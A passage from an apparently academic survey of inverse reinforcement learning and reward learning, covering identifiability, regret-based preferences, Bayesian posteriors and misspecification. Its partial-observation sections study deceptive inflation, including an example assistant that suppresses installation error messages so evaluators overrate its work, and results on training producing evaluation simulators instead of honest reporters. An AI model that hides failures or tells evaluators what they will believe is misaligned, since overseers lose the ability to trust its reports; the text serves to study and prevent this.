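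Potential shaping is harmless in every environment if the discount factor stays the same and the learner ties each reward to a full step, including the state it leads to, because the changes still cancel. It can do harm if the learner ties the reward to the action alone. Suppose roadworks turn the walk into a dead end. A learner that assigns a reward of 1.8 to setting out will predict that the person sets out anyway, but a drinker would stay in.

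S'-redistribution leaves an action's value undetermined when the probabilities of its results change. If the machine now dispenses tea nine times in ten, it is worth 2.8 on average to the person who values tea at 3, and 1.2 to the one who values soup at 3. More extreme pairs of values would fit the old behaviour equally well and could give the new machine any average value. Skalse and colleagues prove this for every action whose results change in probability, if rewards may depend on the result. Old behaviour also gives no information about the value of outcomes that could not occur before, such as the lava in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example.

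Observing the person in a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity. Let t be the reward for tea, w for the walk and h for water at home. On ordinary mornings the person goes out 69 per cent of the time, so with β = 1,

w + 0.9t − h = 0.8

On hurried mornings a drinker goes out 45 per cent of the time, which gives

w + 0.4t − h = −0.2

Subtracting the equations gives 0.5t = 1, so t = 2, and the person can't be the stroller. The learner still can't distinguish the pair (w, h) from (w + 5, h + 5), but adding the same amount to both options at home changes no decision.

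Cao and colleagues prove a general version for maximum-causal-entropy behaviour, in which two environments or two discount factors determine the reward function up to a constant if they differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the ambiguity remains if different potential shapings in the two environments can produce the same reward function. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give designers a test for this condition, which is that a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors must have rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states.

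Even when the test is passed, small measurement errors can change the answer a lot. In the example, the learner gets t by dividing the difference between two measurements by the difference between two discount factors. If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.4, an error of 0.01 in the measured difference changes t by 0.02, but if they are 0.9 and 0.89, it changes t by 1. Cao and colleagues note that this sensitivity often decides whether the method is usable in practice, since the learner has to estimate the frequencies from finite data.

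The learner may also be able to choose the environments in which the person acts. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) assumes that the person acts optimally and that their rewards depend only on the state. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states differ only in scale and zero point. They produce the same behaviour in every environment, so no experiment can distinguish them. A learner that can freely design environments can eliminate all other ambiguity with a small, logarithmic number of experiments, unless the person is indifferent between all states. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks and aims to generalise to new ones.

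Attitudes to risk raise the same difficulty. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies a person who maximises the expected value of U(G), where G is the total reward and U is a curve that represents their attitude to risk. Even if the learner knows all the rewards, two curves can both fit the person's behaviour in one environment but share no optimal policy in another. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the person's optimal policies across all possible environments determine U, once its values at the lowest and highest totals are fixed by convention.

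Some preferences stay hidden no matter how many environments the learner sees. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function is never identifiable if some part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions. Someone who hates rain and someone who doesn't mind it may behave identically, because neither can stop the rain. The difference starts to matter when a machine can keep the rain off them, for example by putting up an awning.

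### Do people judge the reward or the decision?

Comparisons of short fragments could in principle distinguish even a drinker from a stroller. The learner could ask the person to choose between the walk alone and nothing happening. If the person adds up the rewards within each fragment, a drinker with β = 1 picks the walk 50 per cent of the time and a stroller 86 per cent. But a drinker might pick the walk more often than that because it leads to tea.

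Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge fragments by regret, which measures how far the decisions in them fall short of the best ones. The regret of a fragment is

Σ_t (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t))

where V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s onwards. Suppose each step costs 1 until the person reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, so a person who adds up rewards is indifferent. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the person wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. A Boltzmann-rational person who goes by regret, with β = 1, prefers the steps towards the goal 98 per cent of the time.

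Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Only optimal fragments have zero regret, so they rank highest, and together they show which actions are optimal in each state. The proof holds with or without noise, and even if the learner doesn't know the discount factor.

Comparisons based on summed reward can fail in three situations:

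- The person makes no mistakes, so the comparisons reveal only the order of the sums.
- The task can end after different numbers of steps, but the fragments all have the same length. Changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 adds the same amount to every fragment, so no preference changes. But the best policy is now to avoid the goal for ever.
- Each fragment is a single step, as in most reward models for language models. The discount factor then has no effect on the comparisons, so they can't reveal it.

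The proof for whole courses avoids the second problem because it also uses comparisons between courses of different lengths. An extra 2 per step adds 6 to a three-step course and 20 to a ten-step one, which changes the preferences between them.

Comparisons based on regret also leave some reward functions indistinguishable, because potential shaping changes V*(s) and Q*(s, a) by the same amount and so leaves regret unchanged. The drinker and the stroller therefore make the same comparisons, which leave the learner as unprepared for a hurried morning as demonstrations do. Knox and colleagues also collected comparisons from people in a simulated delivery task, and the regret model predicted those comparisons better than the summed-reward model did. People may therefore not make the comparisons that would reveal most about individual rewards.

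### What happens to the posterior

A Bayesian learner approaches these limits gradually. If the person in the café is a tea-lover with β = 1, each choice raises the log odds that they are a tea-lover by 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 1 = 0.46 on average. The odds grow by a typical factor of 1.59 per choice, so the posterior converges on the truth.

Two theorems extend this to infinite pools of candidates when feedback is repeated and independent. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if each candidate implies a different distribution of feedback, the posterior converges on the true candidate, except possibly for a set of candidates to which the prior gives probability 0. In an infinite pool that set can be large, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the true candidate is in it. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that, for a particular true candidate, the posterior probability of any neighbourhood of the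 truth approaches 1 under two conditions. The prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, measured by the average log-likelihood ratio, and statistical tests must be able to reliably distinguish the truth from candidates further away.

Neither theorem helps with what the feedback can't reveal. Split the description of the utility function into a part θ that affects the feedback and a part φ that does not. Bayes' rule gives

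P(θ, φ | data) ∝ P(data | θ) · P(θ) · P(φ | θ)

and therefore P(φ | θ, data) = P(φ | θ). Even when the learner knows θ exactly, its beliefs about φ are still those of the prior.

For example, suppose the street sells only tea and the learner knows that water is worth 1. From unlimited observations of ordinary mornings, it learns only that w + 0.9t = 1.8. If its priors for w and t are independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its final estimate of t has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.74. A second learner is confident that walks are dull, with a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for w, and its final estimate of t has a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Both learners have seen the same behaviour and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but on a hurried morning the first values going out at 1.35 and sends the person out, while the second values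 it at 0.81 and offers water.

### The problem of scale

Doubling all of a person's utilities, or adding 10 to each, changes none of their preferences, so the scale doesn't matter when the right utility function is known. While it is still uncertain, a learner such as Dewey's averages over several candidates, and the scale of each candidate affects the average.

Suppose the learner believes that the person is a tea-lover with probability 2/3 and a coffee-lover with probability 1/3. With the café's utilities of 1 and 0, serving tea has an expected utility of 2/3 and serving coffee 1/3. Multiplying the coffee-lover's utilities by 3 doesn't change the coffee-lover's preferences, but it raises the expected utility of serving coffee to 3 × 1/3 = 1. Serving tea still has an expected utility of 2/3, so the learner should now serve coffee.

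Noiseless choices can't settle which scale is right, because the coffee-lover always picks coffee on either scale. Noiseless choices between guaranteed outcomes don't even show how large one difference in utility is relative to another. Knox and colleagues give the example of a risky action that leads to a win or to a loss of 10 with equal probability, while a safe action gives 0. The person prefers winning to safety and safety to losing whether the win is worth 11 or 9. But the risky action is worth 0.5 on average in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so it is the better action only if the win is worth 11. Choices between gambles would distinguish the two cases, because the person would take the risk only in the first. But as Skalse and colleagues point out, even a complete set of noiseless choices between gambles can't determine the overall scale.

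Boltzmann choices with a known β do reveal the scale of the utility function. With β = 1, the original coffee-lover picks coffee 73 per cent of the time, and the one with tripled utilities picks it 95 per cent of the time. The learner can therefore find out which of the two utility functions is right.

This works only because the learner knows β. Choice probabilities depend on β times the difference in utility, so a coffee-lover with a utility of 3 and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with a utility of 1 and β = 3. If the learner has a prior over β instead, unlimited choices reveal only the product, and the prior determines how much of it the learner attributes to strong preferences and how much to consistent choices.

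A designer could instead rescale every candidate so that its worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1. Amin and Singh use this convention to give equivalent reward functions a single representation. In the café, it would restore the original numbers, and the learner would serve tea. But it also assumes, without evidence from anyone's choices, that getting the favourite drink matters equally to a tea-lover and a coffee-lover. Fixing β = 1 for everyone instead assumes that someone who rarely picks the wrong cup cares more about drinks than someone who is often distracted.

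## What if the person judges from partial information?

Comparisons of whole courses of events reveal their returns up to a constant, but only if the person sees everything that affects the return. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people taught a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging its attempts from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and people who mistook this for a grasp gave it good feedback. A learning algorithm that accounted for this mistake could attribute the good feedback to grasping rather than to the hand being in front of the ball.

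*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out how far this correction can go. It assumes that the learner knows exactly what the person sees, what they believe and how they act on those beliefs. Unlimited feedback then determines the return, as before, in some situations, but in others it doesn't even determine which policy is best.

### Choices that rest on beliefs

Let ξ be a course of events, G(ξ) its return and o what the person observes of it. After observing o, the person gives each course a probability B(ξ | o) and values the observation at its expected return:

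(B·G)(o) = Σ_ξ B(ξ | o) · G(ξ)

The person then compares observations in the usual Boltzmann way:

P(o preferred to o') = σ(β · ((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o')))

These beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each course. Each row must sum to 1, but the beliefs need not be accurate. The model fits Jeon and colleagues' scheme, with the person's belief linking each option to what it stands for.

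The learner can use unlimited choices to calculate the value of every observation up to a constant, just as it calculated returns under full observation. It then has to recover G from B·G. This fails if some change G' to the return function averages out to 0 under the person's beliefs, whatever they observe. The set of all such changes is the kernel of B, written ker B.

Some of these changes are impossible, because a return is a discounted sum of the rewards of states. Let Γ be the matrix that turns rewards into returns. Its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some reward function can produce. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ fits all the person's choices exactly when

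G̃ = G + G' + c, with G' in ker B ∩ im Γ

where c is any constant. They call the set ker B ∩ im Γ the ambiguity. If it contains only 0, the choices determine the return function up to a constant. Otherwise the learner faces a worse problem than potential shaping, which adds the same amount to every course with the same start. G' can raise some returns and lower others, so it can change which policy is best.

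### Two successes that look alike

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a software assistant installs a driver for a graphics card. It may then try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the card. The person sees only the log, and the assistant can suppress error messages by adding an instruction to the installation command.

| What happens after the driver is in place | What the log contains | Return |
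|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops | driver installed | 1 |
| CUDA installation succeeds, errors not suppressed | driver and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA installation succeeds, errors suppressed | driver and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA installation fails, errors not suppressed | driver installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA installation fails, errors suppressed | driver installed | −5 |

The person dislikes concealment, so the hidden failure has a lower return than the visible one. But the person can't tell a hidden failure from a decision to stop, or one kind of success from the other.

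Suppose the person thinks both explanations of a successful log equally likely. If w is the return of success with errors logged and h the return of success with errors suppressed, their choices reveal only that

0.5w + 0.5h = 11

The true values are 11 and 11, but 9 and 13 fit every choice equally well, and so do −989 and 1,011. If the installation succeeds half the time, the expected returns are:

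| Policy after installing the driver | If w = 11 and h = 11 | If w = 9 and h = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Install CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4 |

A learner that settles on 9 and 13 will suppress errors, although the person would rather see them. More comparisons can't correct this, because the person never knows which kind of success they are seeing. Even if the person disliked hidden failures far more, a large enough h would make suppression look best.

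A Bayesian learner relies on its prior here, which can produce perverse results. Suppose it knows everything except how much each kind of success adds to the driver's return of 1, and gives these two amounts independent normal priors with mean 0 and equal standard deviations. If the person thinks both kinds equally likely, the posterior means are both 10, and the learner logs errors. If the person instead suspects, with probability 0.9, that an assistant whose installation succeeded had been suppressing errors, the posterior means become 1.2 for success with errors logged and 11.0 for success with errors suppressed, because the learner attributes most of the added value to the kind of success the person thought more likely. Suppressing errors then has an expected return of 3.5 and logging them −0.9, so the learner suppresses errors, as the person suspected the assistant of doing.

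### When other feedback fills the gap

A second example looks similar but has no ambiguity. The assistant installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A failed NumPy installation produces an error message, and a successful one produces none. The assistant can make success visible with a "verbose" option, but the person dislikes the long log. Python is worth 1, NumPy 5, a failure −1 and the long log −1.

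If the log mentions only Python, the assistant either stopped there or installed NumPy quietly. A person who gives the quiet success a probability of 0.9 values this log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. Many pairs of returns have this average, but the learner can find the right pair from other logs:

1. It compares an empty log, where the assistant did nothing, with a log where the assistant tried NumPy before Python and got an error. The difference is the cost of a failure, which is 1.
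2. Installing Python and then failing with NumPy has a return of 0. Without the cost of the failure, this would be 1, so stopping after Python has a return of 1.
3. The learner solves 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 and finds that the quiet success has a return of x = 6.

The second step works because a failure carries the same penalty wherever it occurs. In terms of the theorem, ker B contains a change that would shift value between stopping and the quiet success, but no reward function produces that change, so it is not in im Γ. This argument does not work for the CUDA example, because each kind of success occurs in only one course of events and the person sees the same log for both.

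The NumPy calculation also works only if the person assigns a nonzero probability to the quiet success. If they are certain that silence means the assistant skipped NumPy, we can't learn from their feedback how much they value a quiet installation.

Whenever two courses always produce the same observation, as in both examples, ker B contains nonzero elements, and only the structure of the rewards can remove the ambiguity. Noise alone may not create ambiguity. Suppose a person is served tea and coffee equally often in a café so dim that they mistake one for the other a fifth of the time. The person values a cup that looks like tea at 0.8 times the utility of tea plus 0.2 times that of coffee, and the weights are swapped for a cup that looks like coffee. The learner can solve these two equations for the two unknown utilities.

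Noise leaves the utility function ambiguous if one outcome looks like a mixture of others. Suppose tea and coffee always look like themselves, while cocoa looks like tea half the time and like coffee otherwise. If all three drinks are equally common, adding 1 to the utilities of tea and coffee and subtracting 2 from that of cocoa changes none of the person's choices. Yet anyone who saw the same kind of drink many times would soon know which it was. Lang and colleagues give a similar counterexample to the idea that distinguishable states are enough to identify the utility function.

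### A learner that thinks the person sees everything

The usual mapping for reward models has no place for the person's beliefs. Trained on such feedback, a learner takes the apparent value of a course for its real return. Lang and colleagues write this apparent return as G_obs. If each course always produces the same observation o(ξ), then

G_obs(ξ) = (B·G)(o(ξ))

The learner then looks for the policy with the highest expected G_obs, called J_obs, rather than the highest expected return, J.

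In the CUDA example, suppose that a person who sees no message about CUDA thinks a decision to stop and a hidden failure are equally likely. To that person, the log looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 of an openly reported failure. With a success rate of one half, J_obs is 4.5 if the learner suppresses errors and 3.5 if it logs them. The learner therefore suppresses them, which lowers the true expected return from 3.5 to 3. It would log them only if the person thought the probability of a hidden failure was above 5/6.

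Lang and colleagues define two ways to go wrong, in terms of the person's errors. The overestimation error of a course is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or 0 if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or again 0. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows

- **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs;
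- **overjustification** if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J.

Suppressing errors is deceptive inflation because it makes the person overestimate the result. Overjustification means giving up real value to avoid being underrated. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

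They prove that, when observations are deterministic, a learner that chooses a suboptimal policy in this way must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly optimal policy that the learner would reject. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The learner's policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal one, so this difference is larger for the learner's policy. It must therefore have a higher average overestimation error, a lower average underestimation error, or both.

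For an example of overjustification, suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only one time in ten and the person suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.9. Stopping after the driver is best, with a return of 1, but it looks like −4.4 to the person. Trying the installation and logging any errors has an expected return of −2.5 and looks the same to the person. The learner therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the person rates an error message above no output, which they suspect hides a failure.

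Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, since it also fits the person's judgements of what they saw. As evidence that the problem arises in practice, Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study in which language models trained on human feedback misled evaluators with little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

The model holds the person's beliefs fixed while the policy changes. If the person knew the assistant's policy and reasoned perfectly about the policy's results, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. But a person who rates logs during training can hardly know what policy that training will produce.

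### Putting the person's beliefs into the mapping

Lang and colleagues tested whether a learner does better when its mapping contains the correct B. They simulated a person, gave the learner the person's exact choice probabilities for all pairs of courses, and fitted a reward to each state by logistic regression. They computed the best policy for the fitted rewards. One version of the learner used B, and the other assumed that the person observes everything. In the table, "suspicion" is the person's probability for a hidden CUDA failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA, and "trust" is their probability for a quiet NumPy success when the log doesn't mention NumPy.

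| Setting | Best action | Learner that assumes full observation | Learner that uses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, success rate 0.5, suspicion 0.5 | install, log errors | install, suppress errors | install, suppress errors |
| CUDA, success rate 0.1, suspicion 0.9 | stop | install, log errors | stop |
| NumPy, success rate 0.5, trust 0.9 | install quietly | stop | install quietly |
| NumPy, success rate 0.5, trust 0.1 | install quietly | install with the long log | install quietly |

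The learner that assumed full observation was wrong in all four settings, while the one that used B found the best policy in three. It failed in a CUDA setting where ambiguity remains, so the fitted rewards could match the feedback perfectly and still lead to a policy that suppresses errors. The theory predicts ambiguity in the other CUDA setting too, and Lang and colleagues attribute the learner's success there to luck. Only the two NumPy results follow from the theorem. In another example, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than those of a learner that ignores partial observation, so a correct mapping doesn't guarantee an improvement.

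In practice, nobody could specify B exactly. Hadamard's stability condition concerns small changes in the data, but here the assumed beliefs are an input too. Lang and colleagues prove a stability result for them, on condition that the ambiguity contains only 0. Suppose the learner uses a matrix that differs from B by at most ρ, measured by the matrix norm (the most that the difference can stretch a vector of length 1). It picks the return function G̃ whose expected values under the wrong matrix come closest to the true B·G. If ρ is small enough, then

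‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q(‖(rᵀr)⁻¹‖, ‖r‖)

Here r is B restricted to the return functions in im Γ, and Q is a fixed polynomial of degree 5. The same bound limits the error in any policy's expected return, so a small enough error in B can cause only a small loss.

How small the error in the assumed beliefs must be depends on the term ‖(rᵀr)⁻¹‖. This term is large when some possible change to the returns almost cancels out in the person's beliefs and so barely affects their feedback. In the NumPy example, quiet success is really worth 5 more than stopping. If the learner overestimates the person's trust by 0.03 when it is 0.9, it infers 4.84 and still installs quietly. If it makes the same error when the trust is 0.1, it infers 3.85, which is less than the 4 it correctly assigns to success with the long log, so it chooses the long log.

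### Beliefs about features

People reading a log rarely form a probability distribution over every sequence of events that might have produced it. Lang and Forré think it more realistic that people judge by features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a bug. In their model, each sequence of events has a true strength for each feature, and its return is the sum of these strengths, weighted by how much the person values each feature. The person's judgement of an observation is the same weighted sum, but with the strengths they believe to be present. For simplicity, Lang and Forré assume that the person reports this number directly.

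One example concerns stories for a child called Alice, who cares about four features and has rated four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting twice story B's features and rating from story D's leaves one unit of non-linear telling and a rating of 2, so non-linear telling is worth 2 to Alice. It follows that moral lessons are worth −1 to her, rule-breaking −2 and scariness 1. The learner can use these values to score any story whose features it knows.

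Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no ambiguity remains, meaning that any change in the feature values that leaves all the person's judgements the same also leaves every true return the same. This holds whenever the true feature strengths of every course are a weighted sum of strengths the person believes they have seen. Without story C, no rating would depend on scariness, so the model would be incomplete if other stories were scary. Prior knowledge can make up for missing data. If the learner knew that a child's value for scariness is always the opposite of their value for moral lessons, three stories would be enough.

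The person doesn't have to judge every observation correctly, but they must sometimes recognise each kind of flaw. Suppose an engineer reviews code and cares about security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code works. If only one program has a security hole and they miss it, their feedback contains no information about what holes are worth to them, and a learner might end up rewarding holes. Now suppose they also review a second program that is the same except that they notice its hole, and they rate it −9 and the first program 1. A learner that knows what the engineer noticed can infer that a hole is worth −10 and correct the rating of 1 to −9.

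The learner still needs to know what the engineer believed about each program. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with a "covering model", which must be able to represent every combination of true returns and judgements that the person's real belief model allows. If the covering model is also complete, every set of feature values that fits the person's feedback under it gives the correct returns, so the learner doesn't need to identify the person's own features. A more flexible model covers more possibilities, but its ambiguity is at least as large as the real model's, so the added flexibility can make it incomplete.

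They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, which the person sees only from the side. The person wants the hand to press when it is over the button and doesn't care which way round the scene is. A model in which any position can have any reward covers the person's beliefs, but it is incomplete because it allows a reward of 1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image, and the person can't tell these positions apart. A model that requires mirror images to have equal rewards still covers the person's beliefs and is complete.

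For practical use, Lang and Forré propose using the internal activity of a large AI model as the features. One copy of the model would process what the person sees and stand in for their beliefs. The learner would fit a linear function from that copy's activity to the person's feedback, then apply it to the activity of a second copy that processes the full course of events. This could work if both copies represent the person's concepts in the same linear way, and research that extracts recognisable concepts from language models gives some reason for hope. It is harder to keep the first copy from representing what the person misses. That may be easy when information is absent from the observation. When the person sees the code but doesn't understand it, the options are more speculative, such as prompting the model to think like a human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of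 it. Lang and Forré have not tested the proposal.

### Can the machine report what the person can't see?

The person could also ask the assistant whether the installation failed. If it answered honestly, they could judge as though they had seen everything. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. They called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge".

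Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal influence diagrams to state the problem. These are graphs whose nodes represent facts about the world, decisions and utilities, and whose arrows show what affects what. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system itself considers most probable. They show that, in suitable environments, the two coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information. Developers might therefore hope to produce honesty by rewarding truthful answers to questions whose answers they can check.

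The trouble is that a second kind of system would earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator, because it gives the answer that its evaluator would judge to be true. They prove two results about systems that respond optimally to their training objective:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every such system is an evaluation simulator.
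- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, training may produce either an honest system or an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that has no preference between systems that perform equally well in training.

In one example, a system learns to predict whether code is correct, and an engineer labels every training example correctly. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's label give the same answers on those examples. The answers differ only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

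The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the simulator, and real training methods may favour one kind of system over the other. But as long as the two systems give the same answers, feedback on those answers is equally likely under both, so it can't reveal which one the training has produced.

The impossibility result therefore applies to methods that use only behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could also base feedback on the system's internal workings, where an honest system and a simulator could differ even when they give the same answer. Their proof assumes that the system describes the world with the same variables as the developers do, which makes the developers' task easier. If it doesn't, the system may have no belief that corresponds to the question, so it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

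## How wrong can the assumed mapping be before the inference fails?

The stability result for the person's beliefs covers only one part of the feedback mapping. A designer can also be wrong about the person's habits, their patience, the options they noticed or the plans they were following. Skalse and Abate argue that, except in very narrow domains, some error will always remain, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. So it matters whether a nearly correct mapping leads to a nearly correct utility function.

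### Where the posterior settles

Suppose the person in the café is a tea-lover who often takes coffee out of habit, so 60 per cent of their choices are coffee. The learner's model leaves out the habit and treats the person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The learner starts with equal odds, and each tea adds 1 to the log odds that the person is a tea-lover, while each coffee subtracts 1. On average, the log odds change by 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per choice. After 100 choices they average −20, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion that the person is a tea-lover. By then, the learner has a 97 per cent chance of favouring the wrong candidate.

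In 1966 Robert Berk worked out what happens when feedback is repeated and independent but no candidate describes it correctly. Under some technical conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidates whose predictions come closest to the real frequencies. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(f) is the real probability of feedback f and q(f | u) is the probability that the mapping assigns to it under utility function u, then

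KL(p, q_u) = Σ_f p(f) · ln(p(f) / q(f | u))

In the café, the divergence is 0.24 for tea-lover, who would take coffee 27 per cent of the time under the assumed mapping, and 0.04 for coffee-lover, who would take it 73 per cent of the time. The log odds of the truth fall at a rate equal to the gap, 0.20. When the mapping is correct, the true utility function has a divergence of 0, the lowest possible, but when it is wrong, a false candidate may be the closest, and more feedback then makes the learner more confident in that candidate.

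A larger pool of candidates doesn't solve this. Let d again be the utility of tea minus that of coffee, and let it take any value. The true d is 1, but the learner's estimate settles at −0.41, because σ(−0.41) = 0.40. Its standard error is about 0.20 after 100 choices and 0.02 after 10,000. With only two candidates, both of which predict a split of 73 to 27, a statistical check would eventually show that neither fits a split of 60 to 40. When d can take any value, the learner can fit that split exactly, so the check no longer reveals the error.

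Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart proved in 2012 that if the assumed mapping is wrong, the posterior can have the wrong width as well as the wrong location. For example, if a person chooses a drink once each morning and has it ten times that day, a learner that counts ten independent choices will report a standard error about a third of the correct size.

For a fixed amount of feedback, a small error in the mapping does limited harm. Björn Sprungk proved in 2020 that a small change in the log-likelihood changes the posterior by at most a proportional amount, but found that the posterior becomes more sensitive as it concentrates. An error of 0.01 in the log-likelihood ratio of every choice multiplies the odds by 1.01 after one choice and by about 22,000 after a thousand. Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan showed in 2015 that two models can be arbitrarily close by common measures and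 still lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. So a posterior may be stable under small changes in the data but unstable under small changes in the mapping.

A learner whose mapping included the habit would draw the right conclusion from the same choices. Suppose habit decides 45 per cent of the person's orders and taste decides the rest. A tea-lover then takes coffee 60 per cent of the time and a coffee-lover 85 per cent. The learner's log odds that the person is a tea-lover rise by an average of 0.19 per choice, to 19 after 100 choices. The learner whose mapping omits habit would also have been right if habit had decided fewer than 32 per cent of the orders, because the person would then have taken tea more often than coffee.

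### Errors that leave the best policy intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the standard models of behaviour can withstand. Let f be the mapping that the learner assumes and g the person's real one, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. With unlimited data, the learner arrives at some reward function R̂ for which

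f(R̂) = g(R)

where R is the true reward function. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if every such R̂ is equivalent to R. They also require that f would lead to an equivalent reward function if it were correct, and that the person never behaves in a way that f rules out.

They use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, R̂ and R have the same optimal policies. Under the stricter one, R̂ and R rank all policies in the same order.

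| The learner assumes the person is | It finds the right optimal policies if the person really | It ranks all policies correctly if the person really |
|---|---|---|
| optimal | takes every best action, and only those | (no guarantee, even without error) |
| Boltzmann-rational | takes the best actions most often in every state | is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| maximum-causal-entropy | (no simple condition) | is maximum-causal-entropy, with any β |

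The assumption in the first row allows no error. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally but always orders tea violates it, because a learner that expects the person to choose every equally good option some of the time will conclude that coffee is worse.

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more error. In every state, the learner takes the person's most frequent action to be the best one, whatever the exact frequencies. It therefore still finds the right policy when the person is noisier than it assumes, or noisy in a different way, as long as the best action remains the most frequent. The coffee habit breaks this condition once the person takes coffee more than half the time. But if the environment stays the same, the learner's best policy is just to do what the person most often does, which imitation could also achieve. The stricter standard matters more when the best option is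 unavailable, and under that standard the model tolerates only a wrong β.

Mistaking one standard model for another can also lead to the wrong policy. A maximum-causal-entropy person with β = 1 values a café offering a choice of two drinks, each worth 1, at 1.69. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip is worth 1.52 to them and water at home is worth 1.2, so they go out 58 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes they are Boltzmann-rational infers that the trip is better than staying home by 0.32. By the rewards alone, however, the trip is worth only 0.9, so staying home is better by 0.3.

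### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

The results in the table are for a learner that knows the person's discount factor and the environment's transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in either one removes the guarantee for all three models. This is a problem because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

Take the drinker again, whose rewards are 1 for water at home, 0 for the walk and 2 for the tea. At the true discount factor of 0.9, going out is better by 0.8. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 and knows the value of the water looks for rewards w for the walk and t for the tea that satisfy

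w + 0.89t − 1 = 0.8

One solution is w = 90.8 and t = −100. If the designer later corrects the discount factor to 0.9 but keeps these rewards, going out is worth 90.8 − 90 = 0.8, less than the water, so the machine advises the person to stay in. If the designer kept the wrong discount factor, the two errors would cancel and the machine would give the right advice.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the same mechanism to explain why even a tiny error in the discount factor is enough to make the inference fail. Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps, and the changes cancel at only one discount factor. But the smaller the error, the larger the offsetting rewards must be to cause a failure. In the example, the advice changes only if the learner values tea below −80. A prior concentrated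 on rewards of about size 1 would practically rule this out. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward functions could weaken their results, but warn that the restricted set must still contain the true one.

Wrong transition probabilities cause problems through S'-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their expected value. In one of their examples, a step to the right on a slippery grid takes the person straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so the person would behave the same way under either. If the grid isn't slippery, every step to the right is straight and earns 1 under the first reward function but −1 under the second.

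### Small errors and large errors

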